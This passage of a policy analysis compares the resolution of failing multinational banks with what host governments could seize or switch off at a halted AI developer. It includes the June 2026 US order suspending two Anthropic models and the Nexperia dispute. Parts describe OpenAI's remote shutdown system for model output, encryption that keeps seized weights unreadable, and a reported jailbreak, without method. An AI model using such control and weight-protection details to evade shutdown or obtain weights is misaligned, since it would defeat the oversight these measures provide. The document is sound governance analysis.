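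Host countries outside the CMGs remained a weak point. A group that included every host would be too big for frank discussion and more likely to leak, so membership depends on how much a local unit matters to the bank as a whole, not to the host country. The FSB's *Guidance on Cooperation and Information Sharing with Host Authorities* (2015) says excluded hosts still need relevant information. It provides for a joint assessment of how much the bank matters in each country, but few hosts had used this assessment by 2025.

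After the 2023 bank failures exposed delays in telling these hosts what was happening, the FSB surveyed its members and added a note on the subject to its *Good Practices for Crisis Management Groups* (2026). Members had found it useful to set up contacts and confidentiality agreements before a crisis, because there is little time to negotiate them once a bank is failing. Some had let outside hosts observe CMG meetings or join regional groups, at the risk of making the discussion less candid. Members also suggested paying attention to time zones, since the countries whose markets open first often have to explain a resolution before anyone else. If the home authority announces a resolution on Sunday evening in New York or London, a regulator in Asia may have only a few hours or none before trading starts.

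## How the reforms fared in the bank failures of 2022 and 2023

Sberbank Europe, Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse failed between February 2022 and March 2023. Each did business in several countries and ran short of cash as customers withdrew their money. Only Credit Suisse was large enough to have a Crisis Management Group (CMG).

### Sberbank Europe

Sberbank Europe was an Austrian bank with subsidiaries in Croatia, Slovenia and several other countries. It belonged to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Western governments imposed sanctions on Sberbank, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Sberbank said Russia's central bank had forbidden it to send money to its European banks. Like LBIE, these banks lost their parent's support within days, but in their case a government had cut it off.

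By 28 February the European Central Bank, which supervised the Austrian, Croatian and Slovenian banks, had declared all three failing or likely to fail. The Single Resolution Board, the EU's resolution authority for large banks, then suspended most of their payments for up to two days and let depositors take out only a limited amount each day. On 1 March it sold the Croatian bank to Hrvatska poštanska banka and the Slovenian one to NLB, both local banks. The banks it sold reopened under their new owners the next morning. The Board left the Austrian parent to be wound up under Austrian law.

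The Board may resolve a bank only if doing so is in the public interest, which roughly means an ordinary winding-up would do too much damage. It applied this test to each bank separately. It thought a disorderly failure would threaten financial stability in Croatia and Slovenia, but not in Austria, where the bank mattered much less to the financial system.

Depositors at the Croatian and Slovenian subsidiaries kept all their money. In Austria, deposit insurance covered up to €100,000 per person, and anyone with more had to wait for the rest until the bank sold its assets. The Russian owner lost both subsidiaries, which sold for a few million euros each.

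Because one supervisor and one resolution authority covered all three countries, no host authority had to guess what the home authority knew. The three banks also came under the same suspension at once. The Board still split up the group, so a shared authority does not guarantee that a firm stays together. The Czech and Hungarian authorities, which were outside this system, closed the subsidiaries in their countries.

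### Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank for technology companies and their investors, lost over $40 billion of deposits by the end of Thursday, 9 March 2023. Customers were set to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning. California's regulator closed the bank on Friday, and the FDIC took control.

SVB's British subsidiary, SVB UK, lost about 30% of its deposits in five or six hours that Friday, according to the FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023). It had about £11.6 billion in assets but could not have survived alone, because it relied on its parent for technology and systems. SVB had no crisis management group, so the FDIC contacted foreign authorities through people it knew from other banks' groups. The Bank of England also said its long relationship with the American agencies had helped.

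The Bank of England had planned to put SVB UK into an insolvency procedure if it failed, because the British financial system did not depend on it. On Friday the Bank announced that it would do so unless important new information emerged, and that SVB UK would meanwhile stop making payments and accepting deposits. But the same small group of British technology companies both borrowed from SVB UK and kept deposits there. Insolvency could have cut them off from their cash and their lender on the same day, and deposit insurance then covered only £85,000.

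The announcement attracted buyers. SVB UK tried to sell itself over the weekend but failed, and on Monday morning the Bank of England announced that it had used its resolution powers to transfer all the shares to HSBC for £1. British depositors lost nothing. The Bank also wrote down capital instruments that SVB UK had issued to its American parent, so the parent lost its investment.

SVB UK had been a branch until 2022, when it became a subsidiary because of British policy on foreign banks and its own plans to grow. If it had still been a branch, its loans and deposits would have belonged to the failed Californian bank. The Bank of England would have had no shares to sell, and the FDIC would have had to help separate the British business the same weekend it took over Signature Bank in New York. Because SVB UK was a separate company, HSBC could buy it in one step, without first working out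 which assets and customers belonged to it.

LBIE had been a separate company too, but nobody could have sold it whole in a weekend. SVB UK was much smaller and mainly took deposits and made loans. The Bank of England could also transfer a failing bank's shares, a power no British authority had over a securities firm like LBIE in 2008. The FDIC moved the American parent's business into a bridge bank instead of letting it stop, which probably kept the shared systems running. The FSB reports that the two authorities coordinated on keeping operations running.

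This still required a buyer as strong as HSBC to come forward within three days. A British law that came into force in July 2025 reduces the need for such a buyer, as the FSB explains. It lets the Bank of England make the banking industry pay to recapitalise a small failing bank before transferring it.

### Credit Suisse's long warning

Credit Suisse was one of the world's systemically important banks, and its resolution had been planned for years. In October 2022, after credit downgrades and rumours on social media that it was insolvent, clients and other firms withdrew up to 15 billion Swiss francs (CHF) a day. The bank survived this first run because it had about CHF 230 billion in cash and assets it could easily sell.

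FINMA, Credit Suisse's home regulator in Switzerland, had begun intensive crisis work in the summer of 2022. From October, members of the bank's crisis management group (CMG) went through valuations of the bank, a draft of the order that would put it into resolution, and a plan for restructuring it afterwards. FINMA gave them English translations of its German legal documents while it was still writing them, and told them that a merger was a possible alternative.

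FINMA did not invite the SEC and New York State's banking regulator to join the group until November 2022. The SEC took some time to join because its commissioners had to approve the group's cooperation agreements. American investors held a significant portion of the bonds that the plan would turn into shares, so the SEC should arguably have been a member years earlier.

The second run began on 15 March 2023, days after SVB failed. Credit Suisse had delayed its annual report, and a large shareholder's widely publicised statement had increased doubts about the bank. That day Credit Suisse asked the Swiss National Bank for CHF 50 billion. By Sunday, 19 March, FINMA considered it no longer viable because it lacked cash, although it still met its capital requirements.

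FINMA was ready to carry out the plan that Sunday. It would have put only the parent company into resolution, wiped out the shareholders and converted over CHF 50 billion of debt into shares. Credit Suisse would have reopened on Monday with new management, a CHF 100 billion loan facility, and core capital equal to about 44% of its risk-weighted assets. FINMA had sent near-final documents to the CMG on Saturday morning. Host authorities later confirmed to the FSB that they had been ready to support the plan and confident it could work.

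### Why Switzerland chose a merger

Instead, UBS, the other big Swiss bank, agreed on Sunday to take over Credit Suisse. The government passed an emergency decree that denied both banks' shareholders a vote on the merger. It also agreed to cover up to CHF 9 billion of losses on certain assets after UBS bore the first CHF 5 billion. The Swiss National Bank offered up to CHF 200 billion of new loans.

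Barclays' attempt to buy Lehman had failed because it lacked two things that the Swiss government provided for UBS's takeover of Credit Suisse. A decree removed the shareholder vote, and public support kept customers and lenders confident during the twelve weeks before the merger closed. It also helped that both banks were Swiss, because one government could decide everything except whether UBS's board would agree.

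The Swiss authorities said they preferred the merger partly because several American banks had just failed, and imposing large losses on bondholders could have spread the panic. They also said a merger would give customers immediate certainty, whereas customers might not trust a recapitalised Credit Suisse on its own. The second reason seems stronger, because customers had left a bank that met its capital requirements, and more capital might not have brought them back.

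A Swiss expert group cited by the FSB interviewed foreign authorities and private institutions, most of whom considered the risk of a global financial crisis much less serious than the Swiss authorities did. Thirteen large investors told the FSB's reviewers that the market had mostly expected a resolution, with losses for bondholders. But investors' later claims that they would have stayed calm are weak evidence of how they would have behaved on Monday morning.

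Swiss authorities had never planned to sell the whole of Credit Suisse through resolution, because the bank was so large and complex. They had a detailed plan for keeping it independent and a private deal that they had to support with emergency laws, but no plan that combined a sale with losses for bondholders.

The table compares who bore the losses in the merger with who would have borne them under the plan.

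| | Merger with UBS | Prepared resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Received CHF 3 billion of UBS shares | Would have received nothing |
| Holders of AT1 bonds | Lost about CHF 16 billion at face value | Would have lost everything |
| Holders of bail-in bonds | Lost nothing | Would have received shares for their bonds |
| Swiss state | Guaranteed some of UBS's losses and one of two CHF 100 billion loan facilities | Would have guaranteed a CHF 100 billion loan facility |

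AT1 bonds are meant to absorb losses after shareholders but before other bondholders. In the merger, shareholders received something but AT1 holders received nothing, because the bonds' terms provided for a write-off if the bank received public support. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the write-off was unlawful, and FINMA appealed. By August 2023, Credit Suisse had repaid the state-guaranteed loans and UBS had given up the guarantee, so taxpayers were no longer exposed to losses.

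### Turning bonds into shares under American law

American law was one obstacle to the plan, because it treats converting a bond into a share as a sale of securities. The issuer must either register the sale with the SEC, which involves a prospectus and audited accounts, or qualify for an exemption. This applies whenever American investors hold the bonds, even if the bonds were issued in another currency and under another country's law.

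The most likely exemption required the same company to issue both the bonds and the new shares, allowed only existing bondholders to receive the shares, and barred paying anyone to persuade them to accept. The SEC does not confirm in advance that an exemption applies, so Credit Suisse had to rely on its American lawyers' opinion.

Even with an exemption, anti-fraud rules could require the bank to tell investors how the resolution had changed its finances. The SEC's staff thought a bank would find it difficult to compile this information over a weekend without preparing in advance. UBS also had to register the shares it gave Credit Suisse's shareholders, but it had until the merger closed in June.

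FINMA had presented the CMG with an approach that it expected to comply with both Swiss and American law. The legal risk therefore probably made the plan less attractive without ruling it out. If the merger talks had failed, FINMA would have gone ahead with it.

### What regulators abroad experienced

The members of Credit Suisse's CMG were much better informed than Lehman's host authorities had been. The FSB's account mentions no host authority freezing Credit Suisse's local assets. The merger kept the subsidiaries open and paying their debts, so host authorities had little reason to freeze anything.

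FINMA also contacted a separate group of Asia-Pacific regulators before 19 March, which helped them coordinate their public statements. Some consequences still surprised regulators elsewhere, or at least required a quick response. After FINMA wrote off the AT1 bonds, the Bank of England, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority and the Single Resolution Board all issued statements to reassure investors in other banks' AT1 bonds.

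Host authorities outside crisis management groups were sometimes informed late, and the FSB also found problems with the type of information they received and the channels used to share it. In a later FSB survey, authorities considered the existing guidance mostly adequate, though the FSB thought putting it into practice more fully could improve coordination.

### Making UBS hold more capital

The merger left Switzerland with one very large bank and no other Swiss bank large enough to rescue it. In June 2025 the government outlined reforms that would let FINMA intervene earlier and impose fines, make banks prepare collateral for emergency loans, and expand the options for resolution. The most disputed proposal would require UBS's parent bank to hold more capital against its foreign subsidiaries.

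Suppose the parent has invested $50 billion in foreign subsidiaries that turn out to be worthless. If it financed the investment entirely with shareholders' money, it can write off the $50 billion without using the capital that supports its Swiss business. If shareholders' money covered only 60% of the investment, $20 billion of the loss would come out of that capital. If it covered 90%, $5 billion would.

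The government wanted 100%, and finance minister Karin Keller-Sutter still insisted on it in June 2026, according to Swissinfo's *UBS* (2026). On 23 September the Council of States, the upper house of parliament, backed 90% by 29 votes to 16, according to trend.at's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament* (2026). A committee of the lower house, the National Council, backed the same figure by 13 votes to 12 on 24 November, but in late November the proposal still needed a vote by the full council.

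UBS estimates that the 90% rule would require about $16 billion of extra capital, according to Colliander (2026), in *Bakslag för UBS*. The bank has called the capital demands extreme and argued that they could hurt its ability to compete with foreign banks under looser rules, according to a Crypto Briefing article reposted by BenLurkin (2026) as *Swiss lawmakers propose transferring UBS capital decision to government*. *Swiss Bankers Association makes urgent appeal to National Council* (2026) reports that the association attacked the committee's decision the same day and warned of consequences well beyond UBS.

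Foy (2026) writes in *‘Switzerland has spoken’. Will UBS leave?* that UBS could keep more of its profits to build up the capital, or shrink its business abroad. The bank's complaint about competition is reasonable, because shareholders' money generally costs a bank more than borrowing. But Switzerland has no other large bank that could take over UBS if it failed, whereas the home countries of its foreign rivals may have one.

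The extra capital would mainly protect Switzerland. It would help the parent sell or close a foreign subsidiary, which could help Swiss customers without reassuring those abroad. The extra capital would not prevent another run, since Credit Suisse met its capital requirements until the end.

### How much the planning helped

Switzerland used parts of its resolution plan even though it chose a merger. Officials had spent months drafting a law for state-guaranteed loans to a bank in resolution, so the government could introduce the loans by emergency decree that weekend and use them to support the merger. The plan also gave the authorities an alternative if the merger talks failed. This probably strengthened their position with Credit Suisse's board, because its shareholders would have received nothing in a resolution.

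In Britain, the insolvency prepared for SVB UK gave potential buyers a deadline. The Bank of England could announce on Friday that SVB UK would enter insolvency if nobody bought it, and keep looking for a better outcome until Monday.

The FSB concludes that the events of 2023 showed its framework to be sound, because the framework gave the Swiss authorities an alternative plan that they could have carried out. This conclusion is generous. The FSB wrote the standard it was reviewing, and it prepared the review in consultation with the authorities involved. The Swiss had months to prepare and knew the bank in detail, yet they trusted a hurried merger more than the plan, which is evidence that the plan wasn't credible, even if it was feasible.

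The merger also left the plan's most important promise untested. Host authorities had said they would support a resolution led by Switzerland, but none had to decide whether to let cash leave a local subsidiary after its parent had entered resolution, while depositors were withdrawing and ministers were asking whether the cash would come back.

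## What each government could seize or switch off at an AI developer

The FSB's standard requires global banks to place loss-absorbing money in their important foreign subsidiaries before anything goes wrong. No comparable rule applies to AI developers, so what a host government could take depends on where the company rents machines and stores copies of its software. A host could usually seize the machines more easily than it could use them to run the developer's model.

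### Buildings and chips

AI developers rent much of their compute. In a job advertisement, OpenAI describes getting capacity from the biggest cloud companies, colocation providers (which rent out space and power for other firms' machines) and other outside operators. One site can therefore involve several companies. Under plans OpenAI announced in 2025, the Emirati company G42 would build a data centre in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and the American firm Oracle would operate it. At Narvik in northern Norway, a joint venture between the British company Nscale and the Norwegian company Aker would own the site, and OpenAI would buy some of its capacity. Plans like these often change, but it is common for a developer to use a site that another company owns.

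When a developer rents a site, the host government can stop the machines without dealing with the developer. Norway could order the owners at Narvik to cut the power, and they would have to obey even if OpenAI or the US government objected. The United States would still have some influence over such a site, because it licenses exports of advanced chips to some countries and could withhold replacements.

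Most governments could seize few AI chips. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, cites an estimate by the research firm Epoch AI that the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. But some American-controlled chips are in other countries, whose governments could seize them.

A host would not need a huge site to run a finished model. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte. It would fit on a portable drive or in the memory of a server with eight 192-gigabyte chips. If the server can produce 5,000 words a second and each user needs 50, it can serve 100 people at once. A health service with 10,000 staff using the model at once would need 100 servers, or 800 chips. Training a new model of similar quality would take far more chips, running for months.

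### Weights, code and keys

Customers usually reach a model through an API, which carries their prompts to the developer's computers and returns the answers. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that when Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, supplies a model this way, the weights never leave its servers. Users indeed don't receive the weights, but the servers may belong to a cloud company and may be abroad. Anthropic also sells its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If one of them answers a German customer from a data centre in Frankfurt, the weights have to be in the memory of chips there.

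A host government that seized those machines might not get a usable model. A developer can encrypt the stored weights and release the key only to machines that pass a check run from elsewhere. Officials who took the drives would then have a terabyte of unreadable data. They could try to extract the weights from a running machine, but this is difficult, and some chips have features designed to prevent it. To run the model, they would also need the source code that divides its work among many chips, and engineers who understood that code.

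Access credentials, the passwords and cryptographic keys that let people and machines into a system, take up almost no space but may matter more than anything else on the site. LBIE's administrators similarly could not secure the company's data because LBHI controlled the system in New York.

Lehman had no asset closely comparable to a model's weights. If Germany had kept a Lehman bond, nobody in London could have had the same bond, whereas a host could copy a model and leave the original in place. A bank regulator can lift a freeze and release the money, but nobody can reliably take back a copy of the weights, because the host might have made another. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they are published. A leaked copy would have the same effect.

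### Staff, cash and customers' property

A host government cannot seize employees, but it can offer them jobs. It would probably find many local employees who could sell a model and adapt it for customers, but fewer who could run the whole service. The employees' access to the systems would also depend on head office.

Cash in a local subsidiary's bank account is the asset most like Lehman's, and a host government could freeze it within hours, but doing so might shut down the service. Suppose the subsidiary has €60 million and pays €20 million a month for power and rented chips. It could run for three months without its parent, but under a complete freeze it couldn't pay its next bill, and the owner of the chips might then cut off access. A host that wanted the service to continue would have to let the subsidiary pay its running costs.

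Customers' data is less of a problem than LBIE's client assets were, because most customers keep their own copies. The developer may also hold copies. Anthropic, for example, required 30-day retention of customer data for its Fable 5 model to investigate misuse. A host country's privacy regulator might want to know what would happen to those records if the company had to stop operating.

Customised models are harder to replace. A hospital might train a model on its own records so that it writes discharge letters in the right format. This often produces a small file of adjustments that works only with the original weights. Even if the hospital owned the file and downloaded it, it couldn't run the model without those weights. A hedge fund whose shares LBIE held through LBI was in a roughly similar position, since its claim could be valid and still depend on a company in another country.

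The table below is an inference from how the industry generally works. Individual contracts will differ.

| Asset | Who usually holds it abroad | Can someone copy or move it? | Does it work without the parent? | Nearest Lehman counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Cloud company or local owner | No | Yes, with power and operators | LBIE's headquarters |
| Chips | Cloud company, local owner or developer | Can move, cannot copy | Yes, with any model the host can load | Securities in local accounts |
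| Model weights | Developer, sometimes a cloud company | Easy to copy | Only with the keys and software | None |
| Source code | Developer | Easy to copy | Only with people who know it | Lehman's shared trading systems |
| Access credentials | Mostly head office | Yes, but head office can cancel them | Rarely | New York's control of LBIE's data |
| Staff | Local subsidiary | Can leave | Partly | Staff on secondment to LBIE |
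| Cash | Local subsidiary's bank | Can move within hours | Yes, until it runs out | Cash held by LBHI |
| Customers' data | Customer, cloud company and developer | Easy to copy | Yes, if the customer has a copy | LBIE's client records |
| Customised models | Developer or cloud company | Often only in part | Only with the original weights | Client securities held through LBI |

### What remote shutdown leaves behind

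OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a system of the same name that can stop the company's models remotely. According to OpenAI, the system connects every research workload in which a model produces output, including output used in training and evaluation. Once someone decides to stop a job, the model's output ends within 35 seconds. OpenAI built the system to survive failures elsewhere in its infrastructure, and if the system itself fails, the models stop producing output.

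Suppose a host government's officials enter a data centre at noon, and the developer abroad immediately decides to stop the jobs running there. The chips would be idle by 35 seconds past noon. Cutting the network cables first would block the developer's instruction, but the machines may well stop anyway, because a system built to stop when its controller fails can respond to a lost connection in the same way.

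Control Room covers research, not customer services, so it is not evidence that OpenAI could cut off a whole country in 35 seconds. The 35 seconds also exclude the time taken to make the decision. A company that receives a government order has to read it and consult its lawyers first, and in June 2026 Anthropic took a few hours to withdraw two models. Even so, LBIE's directors had about a few hours' warning from LBHI, which was not enough time to find another source of cash.

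The officials could still use the chips to run a different model, such as one with published weights. How much worse that would be depends on the task. Nolan reports that models from the French developer Mistral lag behind American ones. She also quotes Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology regulation, who questions whether Europe should pay to close the gap if it is only a few percentage points. If the gap is that small, a published model would probably be good enough to draft a hospital's letters, but it might not be able to defend the hospital against attackers with a better model.

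Any government can switch off a data centre on its territory by cutting the power, or order local networks to block a service. Keeping the developer's model running against the developer's will is much harder, because the government needs the weights, the keys and the software as well as the chips.

### The American order of 12 June 2026

The United States has already used its position as home authority to withdraw models worldwide. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the arrangement that has since developed as a de facto licensing system. It took shape in June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for advanced models and the Commerce Department then issued a compulsory order to one company.

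Anthropic received the department's letter at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday, 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to block every foreign national, inside or outside the United States and including its own employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Rozenshtein says Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

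This halt order was limited. The government did not tell Anthropic to stop training models or delete anything, and American staff could presumably keep using both models inside the company.

The two sides disagreed about the grounds for the order. A tester had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards in Fable 5. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The tester whose finding led to the order was reportedly Amazon, which is an investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its compute from machines Amazon owns.

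Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires one company to get a licence to export something, without public consultation. Rozenshtein notes that the department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. This time it also relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. An expert cited by the Miami Herald said the department had never used that power before. Commerce threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter.

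Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the main legal doubt about treating access to a model as an export. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Giving an Indian engineer in California a copy of the weights would probably qualify. But an ordinary user sends prompts and gets answers without seeing the weights or the source code. The department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because nothing has been revealed.

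The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If users can extract a model's abilities this way, giving them access begins to look like a transfer. Harvard Law Review questions this argument. Engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as this kind of export.

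Rozenshtein finds the legal theory more plausible, at least on its face. He suggests that some answers could themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they contained the information needed to build a cyber weapon. However, Commerce restricted the models as a whole, not particular answers. He also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.

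The objections look strong, but they did not restore anyone's access. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied the same evening because refusing risked prosecution. A hospital abroad would have lost the model just as quickly even if a judge later found the order unlawful.

On 26 June the department began easing the controls by letting Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

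The effects reached other developers. The analysis firm Stratfor reports that on the day of Anthropic's partial release, OpenAI confirmed that under government pressure it would first supply its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner says it is still an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters particularly to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards before the release.

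### What foreign customers and governments did

Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that the ban also covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries. Cyber defenders may have been hurt most, because Anthropic sold Mythos 5 for security work and an older model was a poorer substitute. Many other users probably faced only some inconvenience and a lot of worry, because other models were still available.

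Britain asked for an exemption. The Next Web reports that a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that American officials indicated they were more likely to lift the restrictions for everyone than for one ally. There was a practical as well as a political reason not to exempt Britain alone. If Anthropic could not tell which users were American, it would have had just as much trouble telling which were British.

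The European Commission objected publicly through its spokesman Thomas Regnier, who accepted that such models raised serious security concerns but said measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission said it was examining the practical consequences for European users.

Politicians elsewhere mostly talked about building alternatives. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Whitford, Patel and Newman (2026), in *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down*, found the same debate in India. The French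 AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the order as a further step towards making access cut-offs normal.

No government is known to have seized a data centre, tried to copy the weights or retaliated against American companies. This is some evidence that host governments won't automatically seize whatever they can, but the case was mild. It lasted less than three weeks, Anthropic's other models kept running, and both sides had signalled that they wanted a quick settlement. Most host governments also couldn't have brought Fable 5 back by seizing anything within their reach.

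The order also hurt American interests. Kerry (2026) points out in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that the same administration had been trying to sell American AI abroad. A buyer who has lost access once has reason to pay for a backup. Before June, the risk had been abstract. Wachter told Nolan that Europeans had always known about their dependence but "never really felt" it.

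### How two governments divided Nexperia

The chipmaker Nexperia shows what can happen when two governments each control something the other needs. Nexperia is based in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, and belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. It makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers use in enormous numbers. Its European factories produce the wafers, the thin discs that contain the circuits, and a plant in Dongguan, China, cuts most of them into chips and packages them.

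On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used this way before. This let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions, and the company needed permission to move assets, technology or staff. He feared that essential knowledge and production would leave Europe. Soon afterwards an Amsterdam court suspended the company's Chinese chief executive and put nearly all of its shares under independent management.

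China replied on 4 October by banning Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished products. About 70% of the chips Nexperia made from European wafers were packaged in China, which made them subject to the export ban. The Chinese unit said it would run itself and told staff not to follow instructions from the Netherlands. Head office later stopped sending wafers to the unit, saying the unit had not paid for them.

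Carmakers in several countries warned of stoppages, and Honda cut production in North America. China began granting exemptions in early November, after Trump and Xi met. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, but the court's measures stayed in force and the two halves of the company remained in dispute.

Nexperia was solvent and working normally when the Dutch government stepped in, so in that respect it resembles a halted AI developer more than Lehman does. The Netherlands secured the head office and the technology, and China secured the packaging plant, but neither had a complete production line. A host country with the chips and a home country with the weights could end up in a similar position. The home country would be less exposed if it had plenty of chips of its own. A host country that obtained a usable copy of the weights would not need to bargain at all, whereas China could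 not copy a European wafer factory by taking over a packaging plant.

### Powers in European law

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission authority over general-purpose models offered in Europe, wherever the developer has its head office. Under article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model and request access to it, including its source code. Under article 93, it can ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

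These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, about seven weeks after the American order. Even if they had been in force in June, they would not have helped European users. The Commission can use the AI Act to get a dangerous model off the European market, but not to make a developer keep supplying a model. The Act also doesn't let the Commission take over the weights and run the model itself.

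Most national governments have long been able to requisition property in an emergency, usually with compensation, and that would cover a building or chips. The Dutch law used against Nexperia goes further, because it is meant to keep goods available, but it is doubtful whether a minister could interpret "goods" to include a service that a company provides from computers in another country. Britain classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, which brings government support in an emergency but no new power to take one over.

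On 3 June, nine days before the American order, the Commission proposed ways to reduce this dependence. Its Cloud and AI Development Act aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. That would put more chips within European governments' reach, but an American developer could still control access to whatever ran on them. Only around 10% of public cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard under the proposal. Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble".

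## What governments would probably do after one state halts an AI developer

No government has ordered a leading AI developer to stop training and running all its models. The American order of June 2026 covered only two of Anthropic's models and lasted less than three weeks. It was still the US government's most significant step until then to restrict advanced AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Predictions about a full halt are therefore inferences from Lehman, that order and the fight over Nexperia.

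In this scenario, an AI developer has its head office in one country and has customers, rented data centres and sales subsidiaries in several others. Its home government orders it to stop training and running its newest model everywhere, and the managers obey. The government might believe that the model endangers everyone, or it might want to keep the model away from other countries. Governments in the other countries would probably react very differently to these two motives. The timeline below, which runs from the first hours to later months, assumes a halt for safety. A halt for national advantage is discussed after it.

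### Would a host want to stop too?

Most hosts would lack the weights, keys or software to keep the model running. A host that had all three would have to weigh the model's benefits against its dangers.

Suppose another year's use of the model is worth €10 billion to the country (V). There is a 2% chance (p) that the model does €1,000 billion of harm there (D), so the expected harm is €20 billion. By stopping the model on its own territory, the host removes some share r of that risk. It should join the halt if

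r × p × D > V

If the host has the only working copy, stopping removes all the risk (r = 1). The host avoids €20 billion of expected harm and gives up €10 billion, so it joins. If other copies keep running elsewhere and r is only 0.3, it avoids €6 billion and still gives up €10 billion, so it carries on. With these numbers, the host joins only if r is above 0.5.

For many hosts r would be low, because other developers are not far behind. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They think an agreement between the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years. A host that expects another developer to build an equally dangerous model soon has little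 reason to give up this one.

The value of r also depends on how the danger works. Suppose four countries each run a copy, and each copy accounts for a quarter of the risk to all of them. A country that stops avoids only €5 billion of expected harm, so none of them stops, although each would be €10 billion better off if they all did. They face the same problem as the regulators in the two-country bank game.

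Suppose that one running copy anywhere is enough to cause the whole harm. A country still gains nothing by stopping while the others carry on. But once the other three have stopped, the fourth country's copy is the only remaining danger, so that country does better to stop too. Promises to stop could then work, if each country can check whether the others have kept theirs.

The host also has to decide whether to believe the warning. In its June 2026 letter, the Commerce Department gave no details of its concern, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. If a host thinks there is a 40% chance that a warning is genuine, and expects no harm if it isn't, its expected harm falls from €20 billion to €8 billion, and it keeps the model running even if r = 1. Showing hosts the evidence could therefore matter as much as pressuring them.

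The home government could still pressure the host into joining by threatening to withhold replacement chips. If losing those chips would cost the host €5 billion, continuing would be worth only €5 billion, and the host would join at r = 0.3. The host might also join a narrower halt. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement under which countries would stop the largest training runs but keep using existing models. If the host lost only future improvements, worth perhaps €3 billion, it would join at r = 0.3 without any threats. But a ban on training does nothing about a finished model that is already dangerous.

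The formula is more useful for showing what a decision depends on than for making one. A government that could not tell whether p was 0.1% or 10% would put the expected harm anywhere between €1 billion and €100 billion. Ministers would also hear on the first morning from hospitals that had lost the service, but nobody would ever know which disaster the halt had prevented. This imbalance probably makes hosts less willing to join than the formula suggests.

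### The first hours

The service would stop before any host government acted, just as LBHI had stopped paying before most foreign regulators froze Lehman's assets. An AI developer's head office can switch off the service within hours, as Anthropic's did. Host governments would then decide what to do about idle chips, stored weights, employees and records.

Small host countries would probably be the last to learn of the halt. The German government said it had learned of Lehman's filing from press releases, and in 2023 some host authorities outside the crisis management groups got information late. Bank regulators keep quiet partly because a leak can start a run. A government about to halt an AI developer would have a similar reason for secrecy, because a host with a day's notice could try to copy the model weights.

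The timing could make this worse. The June order reached Anthropic when it was 10:21 pm on Friday in London and 5:21 am on Saturday in Singapore. Officials abroad could easily have learned of it from the news or from Anthropic's statement that evening.

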